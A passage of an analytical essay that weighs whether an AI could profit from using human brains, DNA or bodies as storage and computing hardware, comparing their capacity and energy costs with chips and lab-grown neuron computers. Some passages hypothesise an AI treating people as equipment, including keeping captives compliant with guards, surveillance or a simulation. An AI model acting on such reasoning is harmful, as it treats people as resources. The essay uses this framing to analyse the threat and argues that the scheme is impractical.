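Bartol's method gives a capacity at least 400,000 times larger than Thomas Landauer's. The two results are compatible because Bartol and colleagues measured how many states the tissue could be in, while Landauer measured how much a person can show they have remembered. Describing every synapse in someone's brain would take many terabytes, even if they had learned only one phone number that day.

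The brain seems to use the difference, so it shouldn't be treated as empty disk space that an AI could fill. Landauer speculated that people can retrieve facts so flexibly because they have far more hardware than storing the facts requires. Zheng and Meister suggest that the extra capacity leaves room for inefficient learning rules and a great deal of redundancy.

Mathematical models of memory support the same conclusion. In the simplest ones, synapses can grow stronger without limit, and the number of memories a network can hold rises in proportion to its number of synapses. Real synapses have limits, and once a model includes them, new memories quickly wear away old ones, according to *Computational models of long term plasticity and memory* (2017). Capacity then grows only with the logarithm of the network's size, according to *Memory capacity of neural network models* (2021). Going from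 a million synapses to a trillion would roughly double the capacity instead of multiplying it by a million. Real synapses may store memories more effectively than the ones in these models, but their raw bit count is clearly a poor guide to how many memories they can hold.

### Forgetting, rebuilding and finding

People don't reproduce information exactly, as a hard drive is supposed to, even when they have studied it carefully. Willingham (2015) reports that students lost about 28% of what they had learned when they were tested on recalling facts. When they only had to recognise the right answer, the average loss across 52 experiments was 16%. These averages combine short and long delays before the test, and the loss grows with time.

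People also rebuild a memory when they recall it, using general knowledge to fill the gaps, and they often can't tell which details they have added. This works well for a story, where the plot matters more than the wording, but it would ruin a computer program or a compressed file, where one wrong bit can make the rest useless. An AI could add error-correcting data, as engineers do for other unreliable media, but the person would have to memorise that too, at the same few bits a second.

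The physical record keeps changing too. Karbowski and Urban note that small spines can disappear within days, while large ones can last for months or years. They suspect that the brain holds long-term information in whole populations of spines, so that losing one spine does little harm.

That makes the brain robust but leaves it without addresses. A computer gives every stored item a numbered location, so it can fetch or replace that item without changing the rest. In a brain, one memory involves many synapses, and each synapse can take part in many memories. *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* analyses a simple artificial network of this kind and finds that groups of synapses can jointly hold information that isn't present in the individual synapses. So an AI could not copy a file into a million unused synapses and retrieve it later.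 It would have to teach the person the file's contents and then ask for them, or map and control the tissue as discussed in the previous section.

### What DNA holds

DNA is much better suited to storing files. It is a chain built from four chemical bases, A, C, G and T. Each base can store two bits, so a simple code could write 00 as A, 01 as C, 10 as G and 11 as T. One copy of the human genome has about 3 billion bases, or 6 billion bits, which Zheng and Meister round to 0.8 gigabytes. Most cells carry two nearly identical copies, one from each parent.

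All of a person's cells descend from one fertilised egg, and each division copies the genome, apart from a few random errors. The body's trillions of cells therefore hold nearly identical copies of the same 0.8 gigabytes, which comes to about 11 kilobytes per gram in a 70-kilogram person. Multiplying 0.8 gigabytes by a trillion cells gives 800 exabytes (an exabyte is a million terabytes), but this counts the same data a trillion times.

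The impressive density figures come from synthetic DNA. To store a file, a computer splits it into short pieces, gives each piece an address and adds extra data for correcting errors. A machine then builds a DNA strand for each piece, usually in many copies. To get the file back, another machine reads the strands, and a computer sorts them by address and corrects the errors. One test tube can hold many files mixed together, because each file's strands carry a tag and a chemical reaction called PCR can copy only the strands with the chosen tag.

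In theory, double-stranded DNA could hold 227 exabytes per gram. Each strand's address, the error correction and the spare copies reduce this. Organick, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Probing the physical limits of reliable DNA data retrieval*, recovered files from about ten copies of each strand, a density of 17 exabytes per gram. Gimpel, Remschak and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of state-of-the-art error-correction coding for sequence-based DNA data storage*, needed about two copies and reached 43 exabytes per gram. That figure includes the end pieces that machines need to copy and read the strands.

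These are real experiments, but the files that Gimpel and colleagues stored were only between 5 and 19 kilobytes. At their best density, the DNA holding 19 kilobytes weighs less than a millionth of a billionth of a gram. The per-gram figure is an extrapolation, and nobody has written anything close to an exabyte in DNA.

### The price and speed of writing

Writing data to DNA costs far more than writing it to other media. *Directed assembly of single-stranded DNA fragments for data storage* gives a low-end estimate of $70 million per terabyte for the standard chemical method. *Large‐Scale Distribution of Physical Data Using DNA‐of‐Things Technology in Newspaper Printing* puts the cost at about $500 per megabyte, or $500 million per terabyte, compared with $16 per terabyte for magnetic tape. Gimpel and colleagues give higher figures, about $8 to $14 per kilobyte for a one-megabyte order. Even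 at the lowest of these prices, storing 43 exabytes in a gram of DNA would cost about $3 quadrillion, many times the world's yearly economic output.

The chemistry is also slow. Adding one base to a strand takes four to ten minutes, so a strand of 150 bases takes 10 to 25 hours. Each strand gains less than a hundredth of a bit per second, which is slower than a person memorising digits. Machines compensate by growing many strands at once. A machine growing a million different strands would write at most about 8,300 bits, or one kilobyte, per second.

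Reading DNA is much cheaper than writing it. *DNA diamond formulates a decomposable composite letter constellation model* uses prices at which writing a base costs about 40,000 times as much as reading it once. *Polus*, a paper on decoding DNA data, gives a price of $1,000 for roughly a billion reads. At that price, reading every strand 30 times to catch errors costs one or two dollars per megabyte. Copying is cheaper still, since a PCR reaction costs less than a dollar and can make billions of copies.

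Writing data to DNA will probably get cheaper. Enzymes may eventually build strands faster than current chemistry does and with fewer hazardous solvents, but they are still at the research stage. A late-2026 review, *Computational Frameworks, System-Level Platforms, and Emerging Trends in DNA Data Storage*, lists the cost, speed and scale of writing among the most immediate obstacles. Cheaper synthesis would make DNA a better archive, but it wouldn't give an AI a reason to put the archive inside a person.

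### Files in living cells

Researchers have stored data in living cells, mostly bacteria. In the best-known example, a Harvard team wrote a short digital movie into the genomes of *E. coli* in 2017, as the medical review *DNA storage* describes. The largest amount reported in *DNA Data Storage*, a 2023 review, is 455 kilobytes, which researchers spread over a mixed culture in plasmids, small loops of DNA separate from the main genome. Each plasmid can hold only a limited amount, though yeast can carry longer pieces on an artificial chromosome.

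The attraction is that cells copy the data for free every time they divide, but they also make mistakes. The same review gives a mutation rate in bacteria of 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per base per generation, so the expected number of errors along one line of descent is

errors = bases × 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ × generations.

The 455 kilobytes took up about 2.3 million bases. Bacteria that divide every half hour go through about 17,500 generations a year, which would add about nine errors to the file. Different cells acquire different errors, so reading many cells and taking the most common base at each position would remove most of these errors. Natural selection is harder to deal with, because a cell that loses DNA it doesn't need may grow faster than one that keeps it, and its descendants can take over the culture.

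Short experiments have gone well. *In vivo processing of digital information molecularly* reports that a message in *E. coli* had no errors after 84 hours and 252 generations. This fits the formula, which predicts only about 0.06 errors in that time even for a million bases. *Mobile and Self‐Sustained Data Storage in an Extremophile Genomic DNA* describes a hardy bacterium that can hold data while growing or dormant. The researchers kept one culture growing for 100 days and could retrieve data within one to a few hours. Cells can also rewrite data. *Dynamic Operations in Macromolecular Data Storage* describes an *E. coli* system in which enzymes flip a piece of DNA between two directions, so it works as one rewritable bit.

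Even so, a human would be a poor place to store data. If an AI inserted a file into one cell of an adult, only that cell and its descendants would carry it. To get the file into every cell, the AI would have to start with a fertilised egg, and the result would again be trillions of copies of one file. Storing a different file in each cell would mean building all that DNA separately at the prices above, delivering each piece to the right cell and finding that cell again later. Inheritance wouldn't preserve the data reliably either. A child receives only one chromosome of each pair from each parent, so a file on one of a parent's chromosomes has only about a 50% chance of reaching any given child. Bacteria would be more practical, because they pass their whole genome to both daughter cells, divide in half an hour and need far less upkeep.

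### How they compare with other media

The table compares the brain and DNA with manufactured storage media. The figures for manufactured media are rounded. They describe an 8-terabyte solid-state drive weighing about 10 grams, a 30-terabyte tape cartridge weighing about 200 grams, and a glass plate 12 centimetres square that holds about 5 terabytes, written with lasers by Microsoft's research system Project Silica. The brain's density is based on a weight of 1.4 kilograms.

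| Medium | Gigabytes per gram | Writing speed | How long data lasts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brain, from synapse sizes | 42–420 | no known method | days to years for a single spine |
| Brain, from memory tests | 0.0001 | about 2 bits/s retained | up to decades, with losses and changes |
| Human body, one genome | 0.00001 | set at conception | a lifetime |
| Synthetic DNA | 43 billion | under 0.01 bits/s per strand | thousands of years in good conditions |
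| Solid-state drive | 800 | gigabytes per second | about 5–10 years |
| Magnetic tape | 150 | 400 megabytes/s | about 30 years |
| Glass | 75 | about 3 megabytes/s per laser beam | thousands of years, judging by ageing tests |

The most generous estimate of the brain's storage density, which counts every synapse as usable storage, is about half the density of a commercially available drive. Measured by what people can recall, the drive is about eight million times denser. It is also billions of times faster to write to, and it returns the same file each time.

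DNA is the only biological medium in the table that stores more data per gram than the machines, holding about 50 million times as much as the solid-state drive. An AI that wanted to keep huge archives for centuries and seldom read them might well choose DNA if writing became cheap enough. But DNA can store 43 exabytes per gram without a human body. Putting a gram of it into a 70-kilogram person would divide the density by 70,000, and the AI would also have to look after the person.

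DNA also lasts longer outside a living body. Water and oxygen slowly break it down, so archivists can dry it, seal it in a capsule that keeps both out, and store it cold. *Emerging Approaches to DNA Data Storage* notes that scientists have read 300,000-year-old DNA from a bear's bone, though that was a short genome, not a complete archive. Even well-kept DNA decays. According to *Information decay and enzymatic information recovery for DNA data storage*, an archive meant to last longer needs more spare copies, which lowers its density, although enzymes can repair some of the damage before the DNA is read. Living cells constantly repair their DNA, but they also make errors when copying it, and a human body, unlike a sealed capsule, needs food and lasts a century at most.

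## What it costs to raise and maintain a whole human

The figures that favour the brain include only the 20 watts it uses itself, but a brain can't run without a heart, lungs and a liver, and the liver alone uses more energy than the brain. Step 3 of the argument is that the brain keeps its advantage after counting everything a living person needs. A fair comparison also has to count what a chip needs, including cooling, a power station and a factory.

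### From the brain to the household

Counting the whole body's 100 watts cuts the brain's lead to a fifth, and producing the food takes more energy. *Energy input and food output* (Rasul, Bruckner and colleagues, 2024) traces the fuel, electricity, fertiliser and machinery behind the world's food. In 2019, one unit of food energy took about 1.1 units of other energy to farm and process. Shops, storage and cooking could double that, so feeding a 100-watt body may take about 220 watts of fuel and electricity. The true figure may be higher. The UN (2026) estimates that food takes about 30% of the world's energy use, twice the share that Rasul and colleagues get by doubling their figure.

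Americans use much more energy to feed themselves. The University of Michigan's *U.S. Food Systems* (2026) gives 13 units of mainly fossil energy per unit of food energy, or 1,300 watts for a 100-watt diet. Armstrong, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating energy consumption and GHG emissions in the U.S. food supply chain*, put the total for 2016 at 7,500 petajoules (a petajoule is 10¹⁵ joules). Divided among 323 million people, that is about 740 watts each, or six times the energy in what they eat. This lower estimate leaves out packaging materials, farm machinery and some of the energy that goes into fertiliser. Kitchens and restaurants account for 32% of the total, slightly more than farms.

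An AI that cared only about saving energy would choose a diet that takes less energy to produce. By Rasul and colleagues' figures, meat, fish, eggs and dairy take almost 60% of the energy but supply only 18% of the calories, while cereals return 2.5 units of food energy for each unit put in. A 100-watt diet of cereals would therefore need only about 40 watts for farming and processing. West Africa's whole food supply has a slightly better ratio than cereals do, but farmers there do much of the work by hand, and the study doesn't count human labour as an energy input. About 857 million people worldwide work in agriculture, and an AI could not use their brains as hardware while they spent the day farming.

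Besides food, people need housing, clean water, clothing, health care, schooling and transport. Researchers who study "decent living standards" add up the energy required to provide everything a person needs for basic wellbeing, including the energy used to produce food. *Energy requirements for securing wellbeing in Switzerland* (Millward-Hopkins, Fisch-Romito and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier studies arrived at 10 to 30 gigajoules per person per year, or about 320 to 950 watts. Its own estimate for Switzerland in 2020 is about 1,170 watts, of which health care and education take about 130, more than the energy in the food itself. The energy behind everything the Swiss actually consumed in 2019 came to about 4,700 watts per person. Worldwide, total energy supply in 2025 was just over 600 exajoules (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules), or about 2,400 watts per person, according to the Energy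 Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026*.

An AI that regarded people as equipment could leave out some of these requirements. Transport is one of the largest items in the Swiss estimate, and people used as processors would not need to travel. But they would still need housing, and 15 square metres per person takes about 18 tonnes of concrete and one tonne of steel, according to *Material Requirements of Decent Living Standards*. Infants, the sick and the old would also need care from other people or from robots, which use energy too.

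### What a wheat field could power instead

Energy totals leave out the sunlight that crops absorb, but the same land could be used for solar power, so the two uses can be compared directly. *Photovoltaic-driven microbial protein production can use land and sunlight more efficiently* (Leger, Matassa and colleagues, 2021) reports average crop yields and the measured output of 628 solar farms.

1. A square metre of wheat yields about 1,390 kilocalories a year, or 1.6 kilowatt-hours. Where the ground receives 1,500 kilowatt-hours of sunlight per square metre a year, a middling amount, wheat turns 0.11% of it into food.
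2. Someone who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day needs 730,000 a year, which takes about 530 square metres of wheat.
3. The typical solar farm turns 4.9% of the sunlight on its whole site into electricity. That is far below the 20% or so that a panel achieves in tests, because it allows for gaps between the rows, dirt, heat and electrical losses. It works out at an average of 8.4 watts per square metre, day and night.
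4. Panels on the wheat field would therefore supply about 4,400 watts.
5. An Nvidia B200 accelerator draws about 1,000 watts, or 1,700 with cooling and the rest of its system. The field could run 2.6 of them.

The result depends heavily on the food.

| Food | Sunlight turned into food | Land per person (m²) | Solar power from that land (watts) | B200s it could run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
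| Soybeans | 0.08% | 720 | 6,100 | 3.6 |
| Wheat | 0.11% | 530 | 4,400 | 2.6 |
| Maize | 0.20% | 280 | 2,300 | 1.4 |
| Sugar beet | 0.35% | 160 | 1,400 | 0.8 |
| Microbial protein | up to 0.4% | 140 | 1,200 | 0.7 |

Actual land use is much higher. Food production takes about 2,000 square metres of cropland and 2,200 of pasture per person, according to Rasul and colleagues. Part of the reason is that much of the harvest goes to animal feed and biofuels, according to Project Drawdown's *Only half of calories produced on croplands are available for human consumption*. Solar panels on the cropland could power about ten B200s per person, and panels on all the land could power about 21.

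A B200 running a mid-sized language model can hold 512 conversations at once, so solar panels on the wheat field that feeds one speaker could power about 1,300 chatbot conversations. At the sustained efficiency of Nvidia's B300, the panels could also power about 4 to 40 times as many raw operations a second as the brain's synapses perform, even though raw operations are the measure on which the brain does best. Wheat does have one advantage over solar power, which is that grain keeps for years, while solar electricity has to be stored in batteries for use at night.

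An AI could avoid farming by feeding people protein from bacteria, which needs no fertile soil. Leger and colleagues estimated the efficiency of each step, mostly from laboratory measurements. Electricity splits water to make hydrogen, at about 70% efficiency. Bacteria grow on the hydrogen and on carbon dioxide from the air, keeping about 32% of the energy. The producer then has to discard everything except the protein, about 45% of the energy, because the nucleic acids in bacteria can give people gout. Capturing the carbon dioxide, supplying nutrients, stirring and drying use more electricity. Altogether, about 8% of the energy in the electricity, or at most 0.4% of the energy in the sunlight that generated it, ends up as food.

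That is over three times better than wheat, and the gain is greater for protein alone. One hectare could meet the protein needs of more than 500 people, while a hectare of soybeans could meet the needs of 40. But a person who got all their energy from this protein would still use about 1,200 watts of electricity, 60 times what the brain needs. Nobody could live on protein alone, though some bacteria also make oils. If people could eat the whole microbe, as farm animals can, the figure would fall to about 600 watts. Chips running on 600 watts would perform between half and five times as many operations as the brain, which makes them roughly level with it. Synthetic food could improve further, but even a perfect process would need 100 watts of electricity to supply 100 watts of food energy.

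### The same account for machines

The 1,700 watts for a B200 and its surroundings don't include the energy used to make the chip. If one accelerator, with its share of the server and building, took 10 megawatt-hours to make, about as much electricity as an American home uses in a year, that would add 230 watts when spread over five years of use. Building the solar panels would add perhaps 5%, since panels typically generate as much energy as it took to make them within a couple of years and last for decades. The total is about 2,000 watts for a 1,000-watt chip. Counting everything needed to build and run the chip therefore roughly doubles its energy use, while counting everything needed to raise and maintain a person with a decent life multiplies the brain's by at least 16.

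Both look worse if the electricity comes from fossil fuel. In 2016, American power stations and transmission lines delivered 39.5% of the energy in their fuel as electricity, according to Armstrong and colleagues. At that efficiency, supplying the same 2,000 watts would take about 5,100 watts of fuel.

Machines also need water. *Sam Altman gets defensive about AI's massive electricity usage* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites a forecast that by 2050 making chips for data centres will take 29.3 trillion litres a year, up from 4.1 trillion now, and generating power for the data centres will take 22.3 trillion. Farms use far more. American irrigation alone took about 160 trillion litres in 2015, based on the University of Michigan's daily figure.

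Accelerators cost several times as much as the electricity they use over five years, and their owners have to replace them when they wear out or become outdated. Part of the price is profit, which an AI with its own factories would not have to pay. Chip factories and power stations still depend on human workers, so for now the cost of every machine includes the upkeep of those workers. This dependence gives an AI a reason to keep workers until robots can replace them, regardless of how efficient their brains are.

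At present, feeding people takes far more energy than computing does. According to *Sam Altman compares AI energy use to the cost of "training" humans* (Thubron, 2026), the world's data centres use about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. Farming and food processing use about 12,300 terawatt-hours of energy a year, about 30 times as much, and only some of the data centres' electricity goes to AI.

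### Raising a person and training a model

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, caused a public argument in February 2026 by counting the energy it takes to raise a person. Asked about ChatGPT's energy use at an event in New Delhi, he said, "It also takes a lot of energy to train a human", and mentioned 20 years of life and all the food eaten in that time. He also counted the evolution of the 100 billion people who have ever lived (The Indian Express, 2026). He thought a fair comparison would cover only the energy that a trained person and a trained model each need to answer a question, and that AI had probably caught up on that measure.

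Critics replied that a person eating 2,000 kilocalories a day for twenty years consumes about 17 megawatt-hours, while an outside estimate for training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, is 50 gigawatt-hours, enough food energy to raise about 3,000 people. Others objected to the comparison itself on moral grounds, which don't depend on the numbers. Sridhar Vembu, chief scientist of the software company Zoho, wrote that he did not want to see technology equated with human beings, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman's AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (2026).

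The critics' arithmetic is right, but it counts too little of the energy a person uses. At 10 to 30 gigajoules a year for food, housing and other needs, a 20-year upbringing takes about 56 to 170 megawatt-hours, so GPT-4's training used as much energy as 300 to 900 upbringings, not 3,000. Altman's appeal to evolution doesn't make the comparison more favorable to the model. Language models learn from text written by those same people and their descendants, so if humanity's history counts toward the energy needed to produce a person, it should count toward the model's total too.

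Olin-Ammentorp makes a similar comparison with a smaller model. A body that uses 100 watts for 25 years consumes

100 watts × 25 years × 8,766 hours a year ≈ 22 megawatt-hours,

about the energy needed to train a model with 10 billion parameters. Such a model knows much less than an educated adult, so per learner the brain is impressively cheap to train. It also has no separate training phase. A person can learn something in the morning and use it in the afternoon, whereas engineers usually have to train a model again to change what it has learned.

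But a trained model is a file, and its owner can copy it exactly. Each copy's share of the training is

training energy per copy = total training energy ÷ number of copies.

Divided among 3,000 copies, the energy used to train GPT-4 equals the food energy of one childhood per copy. Divided among 100,000 copies, it is half a megawatt-hour each, or about seven months of food energy. A 100-gigabit link can send a 35-gigabyte model in about three seconds. If the owner of one copy improves it, every other copy can receive the improvement as quickly.

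An adult cannot be copied, so each additional engineer takes as many resources to raise and educate as the first. Raising eight billion people to the age of 25 takes about 630 exajoules of food energy, slightly more than the world's total energy supply for a year, and each new generation needs that much again. The energy for raising the present generation has already been used, but that helps only until those people grow old. Companies also replace their AI models, often within a year or two, but one new training run updates every copy, and the old hardware can usually run the new model.

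### Sleep, illness and refusal

People are also unavailable for much of their lives. Suppose an AI could use a person for every waking hour between the ages of 25 and 65, which is far more than any employer gets. It would have to support the person 24 hours a day for 65 years to get 16 hours a day for 40 years, so each hour of use would require about 2.4 hours of upkeep. If it supported the person until 80, each hour of use would require 3. Sleep saves little energy because the brain keeps working. Even in deep sleep, a brain region's energy use falls only to about half its waking level, according to *From a Demand-Based to a Supply-Limited Framework of Brain Metabolism*.

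Upkeep rises with illness and age. Millward-Hopkins and colleagues note that people with chronic conditions need more care and that older people may need warmer homes. A technician can replace a failed chip and load the same model from a backup, but when a person dies, what they knew is lost except for what they taught or wrote down, and raising a successor takes two decades or more. The successor's brain is also roughly the same as the one it replaces, whereas a replacement chip is usually better.

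Human bodies need breathable air at a suitable pressure, and a core temperature a few degrees too high or too low can kill. *Decent Living Standards* sets a minimum of 50 litres of water a day for each person and requires heating or cooling where the climate makes it necessary. Chips don't need to breathe and can run at temperatures that would burn skin, which would matter to an AI expanding into deserts, the deep sea or space. But in the New Delhi interview, Altman called putting data centres in space "ridiculous" for now, because launches cost too much and a broken chip in orbit is hard to fix.

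Unlike chips, people may also object to being used as hardware. They can stop cooperating, sabotage the equipment or organise with others. Preventing this takes guards, locks and surveillance, and prisons usually spend far more on staff than on food. Better treatment might win people's consent, but it would require more upkeep. The machines in *The Matrix* keep their captives compliant with a simulation, which would need a lot of computing power. If each captive's share took only one graphics card like the RTX 4090, which draws 450 watts, the simulation alone would use more than 20 times as much power as the captive's brain.

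### What is left of the 20-watt advantage

The brain compares best with the chips of 2026 on raw operations per joule, where it leads by 3 to 30 times. The table shows how that lead changes as more energy uses are included. Every row after the first doubles the chips' own power use to cover cooling, manufacture and power supply. A number below 1 means the chips are ahead.

| What the account includes | Watts per person | Brain's lead over chips |
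| --- | --- | --- |
| Brain and chip alone | 20 | 3–30 |
| Whole body | 100 | 1–12 |
| A decent life | 320–950 | 0.1–4 |
| A decent life, plus childhood and sleep | 770–2,300 | 0.05–1.6 |

The second row leaves out the energy needed to produce the person's food. In the last row, the brain remains more energy-efficient than chips only if its number of synapses is close to the highest estimate and the person uses little more energy than a decent life requires. The table also assumes that the AI could use every synaptic signal for its own work, which nobody knows how to do. For finished work such as conversation, chips use less energy than even the brain alone, which uses 6 joules per word. Including the rest of the body raises the human figure to 30 joules.

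Better farming, cheaper housing and synthetic food could all bring the figures in the lower rows down towards the figure in the second row, but not below it, because the body would still need 100 watts.

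## Growing neurons without a person

Most of the energy a person needs goes to the body and the household, and very little goes to neurons. An AI that wanted living neurons might therefore do better to grow them without the rest of the person. Step 4 of the argument is that the AI would need the whole person anyway.

Researchers have been connecting lab-grown neurons to machines for more than 25 years. Steve Potter's laboratory at Georgia Tech began connecting cultured rat neurons to robots around 1999 (Buntz, 2026, *We ran the Doom neuron experiment 601 times in the cloud*). In 2004 Thomas DeMarse at the University of Florida trained 25,000 rat neurons to fly a simulated fighter jet. Since 2025 the Australian company Cortical Labs has sold a machine that runs programs on human neurons.

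### How a biological computer works

The neurons in these machines are grown from blood or skin cells, not taken from anyone's brain. Technicians turn some of the cells in a small sample into stem cells, then use chemical signals to turn those into neurons. Stem cells keep dividing, so one sample can supply neurons indefinitely. The technicians then place the neurons on a multielectrode array, a chip with dozens or thousands of tiny electrodes, where the cells grow connections to one another. For *Embodied Neurocomputation* (2026), Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues spent 30 to 40 days making their neurons and waited another 60 for them to mature on the chip.

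Once the neurons are active, software runs them in a loop.

1. It encodes the problem as electrical pulses. In a game, for example, faster pulses might mean that a ball is closer.
2. The neurons respond with pulses of their own, which spread through whatever connections they have formed.
3. The software decodes the response. It usually counts the pulses at particular electrodes and converts the counts into an action, such as moving left.
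4. It gives feedback by stimulating the neurons again, in a way that depends on whether the action worked.

Neurons in a dish can't be rewarded with food or praise, so Cortical Labs gives them feedback by varying how predictable their stimulation is. After a good move, the neurons get a short, regular burst of 100 pulses a second. After a bad one, they get four seconds of slow, random pulses. This is based on the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, according to which neural systems act to make their surroundings more predictable. If Friston is right, the cells should change their activity until the random pulses stop.

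The machine has to do the work of a body. It filters out waste, controls the temperature, mixes the gases that the cells need and pumps everything around, as Brett Kagan, the company's chief scientific officer, explained in Live Science's *World's first computer that combines human brain with silicon now available*.

### Pong

The best-known experiment is DishBrain, which Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022) describe in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*. They put about 800,000 mouse cells on each chip, or between 100,000 and a million human cells, depending on the method used to make them, and connected the chip to the video game Pong. Eight electrodes signalled the ball's position to the neurons. Activity in two other areas of the chip moved the paddle up or down.

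The researchers compared the first five minutes of each 20-minute session with the rest. Across 399 sessions, rallies got longer in both the mouse and the human cultures, but not in any of the three controls: chips with fluid but no cells, cultures that moved the paddle without receiving any information about the game, and a simulation that moved the paddle at random. Kidney cells, which don't produce electrical pulses, didn't improve either. In a second experiment of 486 sessions, cultures improved only when they received both kinds of feedback pulse, and not when they received only signals for the ball's position.

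These controls make it unlikely that the equipment alone produced the result, but it is less clear how much the cells learned. The human cultures started out worse than the controls and finished ahead, so part of their improvement was only making up the initial gap. They also didn't reliably retain what they had learned from one day to the next and seemed to start again each session, which would make them of little use to an AI as processors. Kagan and colleagues suggest that the learning didn't last because neurons from the cortex don't specialise in long-term memory.

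### Speech and chaotic equations

In 2023, Feng Guo and colleagues at Indiana University built Brainoware, which computes with an organoid (a small ball of brain tissue grown from stem cells). It uses a method called reservoir computing, in which electrical pulses enter the organoid, the signals mix and echo in the tissue, and a simple program learns to read an answer from the resulting activity. Its accuracy on a speech-recognition task rose from about 51% to 78% with training, according to *Real-time sensing-integrated organoid-on-a-chip platforms*. *Advanced Brain‐on‐a‐Chip for Wetware Computing* gives it a score of 0.82 for predicting the behaviour of a chaotic equation, where 1 would be perfect.

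*Brain Organoid Computing* (Talavera and Ulmann, 2025) stresses how quickly Brainoware learned the equation. Brainoware went through the training data four times, while a conventional neural network needed 50 passes to beat it. The paper calls this a cut of more than 90% in training time, but the number of passes doesn't show how long training took. A computer can make 50 passes through a small dataset very quickly, whereas the tissue has to receive every pulse in real time.

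Almost any physical system can serve as the reservoir in reservoir computing if its state depends in a complicated way on its recent inputs. Researchers have even used ripples in a bucket of water. The rise in accuracy suggests that the organoid itself adapted, which water can't do, but a conventional program still turned its activity into an answer.

### Who was playing Doom?

In February 2026 Cortical Labs released a video of 200,000 human neurons playing Doom, a 1993 game in which the player explores corridors and shoots monsters. Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* reports that the character moved clumsily and died often. Sean Cole, an independent researcher, had paired the neurons with a standard learning algorithm at a hackathon.

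The conventional software handled much of the task. One program turned the picture on the screen into pulses, and another, the decoder, turned the neurons' responses into moves. As Buntz (2026) reports in *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*, Cole warned in his documentation that the decoder "tends to start becoming a policy head", meaning that it could learn to play the game itself and ignore the neurons. Cole therefore added switches that replace the neurons' signal with noise or silence, so that anyone could check whether this was happening.

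Buntz tried the switches in 601 runs. In the 451 runs on an Nvidia H100, the player passed a modest score in 27% of games with the signal intact, 7% with noise and 8% with silence. Buntz concluded that the decoder wasn't ignoring its input. But software, not living neurons, supplied the signal in these runs, so the system could make this much progress without any biology.

Scientific American reports that the neurons and algorithm together did better than the algorithm alone, which is some evidence that the cells contributed. A stronger test would use Cole's switches on a live culture.

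### Tests that hold the software still

Zhou and colleagues, who work at Cortical Labs and Honda, avoided Cole's problem by fixing the encoding and decoding software in advance, so that only the neurons could change during a trial. Their task was also much simpler than Doom. A simulated creature on a 6-by-6 grid looked for food by smell, and the neurons received one of three signals, depending on whether the smell was strongest to the left, straight ahead, or to the right or behind. The neurons had to respond by making the creature turn left, move forward or turn right.

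Using 26 cultures and some 4,000 hours of play, the researchers tried about 1,300 ways of stimulating the neurons and found 12 that produced consistent learning. Guessing would give the right action 33% of the time. In the best 1% of configurations, the neurons chose correctly 39% of the time in the first of five short episodes and 53% in the last. Accuracy stayed near 10% on chips with fluid but no cells, and at about a third when the researchers shuffled which electrodes stood for which action.

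The 53% figure is probably too high, because the researchers picked the best configurations by their performance in the same experiment, and some will have done well by luck. In the top 10%, accuracy rose only from 35% to 42%. But the stimulation settings that worked on some cultures also worked on others, which would be unlikely if luck explained everything.

Zhou and colleagues also compared the neurons with a small artificial network. After the same number of moves, the best cultures scored 1.25 times as much as the network, which needed at least four times as many episodes to catch up. Learning from so few examples is the most interesting advantage cultured neurons have shown. It could be useful where every attempt is slow or expensive, as with a physical robot. On a simulated task like this one, extra attempts take a computer almost no time or energy, and a program with three rules would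 have chosen correctly every time.

A group in Dresden with no stated link to Cortical Labs has tested a neuron culture on images. In *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks*, Schottlender, Volkova and colleagues (2026) shrank handwritten digits to 16 pixels and sent each pixel to its own electrode. Accuracy at telling 0 from 1 reached 95.6% in their best session. Most of that accuracy didn't depend on the neurons learning, since a decoder trained on their responses had reached 91.9% before the neurons received any feedback. With four kinds of image, accuracy fell to 50.6%, compared with 25% for guessing.

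### How many neurons, and how much power?

Dresden's experiment used a culture in a CL1, the machine that Cortical Labs has sold since March 2025. A CL1 costs $35,000, or $20,000 each in a rack of 30, according to HotHardware's *Cortical Labs Ships $35K Bio-Computer With Human Brain Cells For AI Research*. Customers can also use one remotely for $300 a week, according to TechRadar's *What a deal! You can now rent human brain cells*. Cortical Labs says the machine keeps neurons alive for up to six months.

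In March 2026 the company announced two small data centres. Tom's Hardware's *Human brain cells set to power two new data centers* lists 120 units for Melbourne and up to 1,000, in phases, for Singapore. So far Singapore has a 20-unit prototype, hosted by the medical school NUS Medicine (2026), which showed it to guests on 6 August. Bloomberg's *Human Brain Cells Run New Data Centers in Singapore, Melbourne* (2026) describes the technology as years or decades away from challenging mainstream chips.

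Reports differ on how many neurons a unit contains. IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) gives 800,000, which would make 16 million in the Singapore rack. Schottlender and colleagues also give 800,000. Tom's Hardware gives 200,000, and TechSpot's *That Doom-running, human brain cell-powered computer is headed for data centers* links the larger figures to coverage of DishBrain. Probably 800,000 is what a unit can hold and 200,000 is closer to what the company now puts in. Scientific American uses the two numbers this way, and Zhou and colleagues, some of whom work for the company, report placing 200,000 neurons on a chip, though they seem to have used only half as many in some cultures.

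Reports of power use differ even more. Cortical Labs' chief executive, Hon Weng Chong, has said that a CL1 uses less energy than a handheld calculator, but the company's figure is about 25 watts. Zhou and colleagues monitored 67 units for two days and found a median of 22.7 watts, which supports the company's figure. A basic pocket calculator uses well under a thousandth of a watt, so Chong's claim can only be true of the cells alone. If cultured neurons use as much power as neurons in a brain, 200,000 of them need about 47 millionths of a watt.

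Racks also need some shared equipment. ChannelLife reports that a rack of 30 units draws 850 to 1,000 watts, or about 28 to 33 watts per unit. *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating* (Stan, 2026) notes that an AI rack can draw far more, over 100 kilowatts. But low power is an advantage only if the rack does useful work, and according to IO+, nobody has published benchmarks comparing it with ordinary servers.

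The Dresden experiment took about three hours to show the neurons 1,000 digits, or 10.8 seconds each. At 22.7 watts, processing each 16-pixel image used about 245 joules. As a rough comparison, an average chatbot reply of about 300 words used 95 joules on a B200, or about 160 including the rest of the data centre.

### Half a million times the power per neuron

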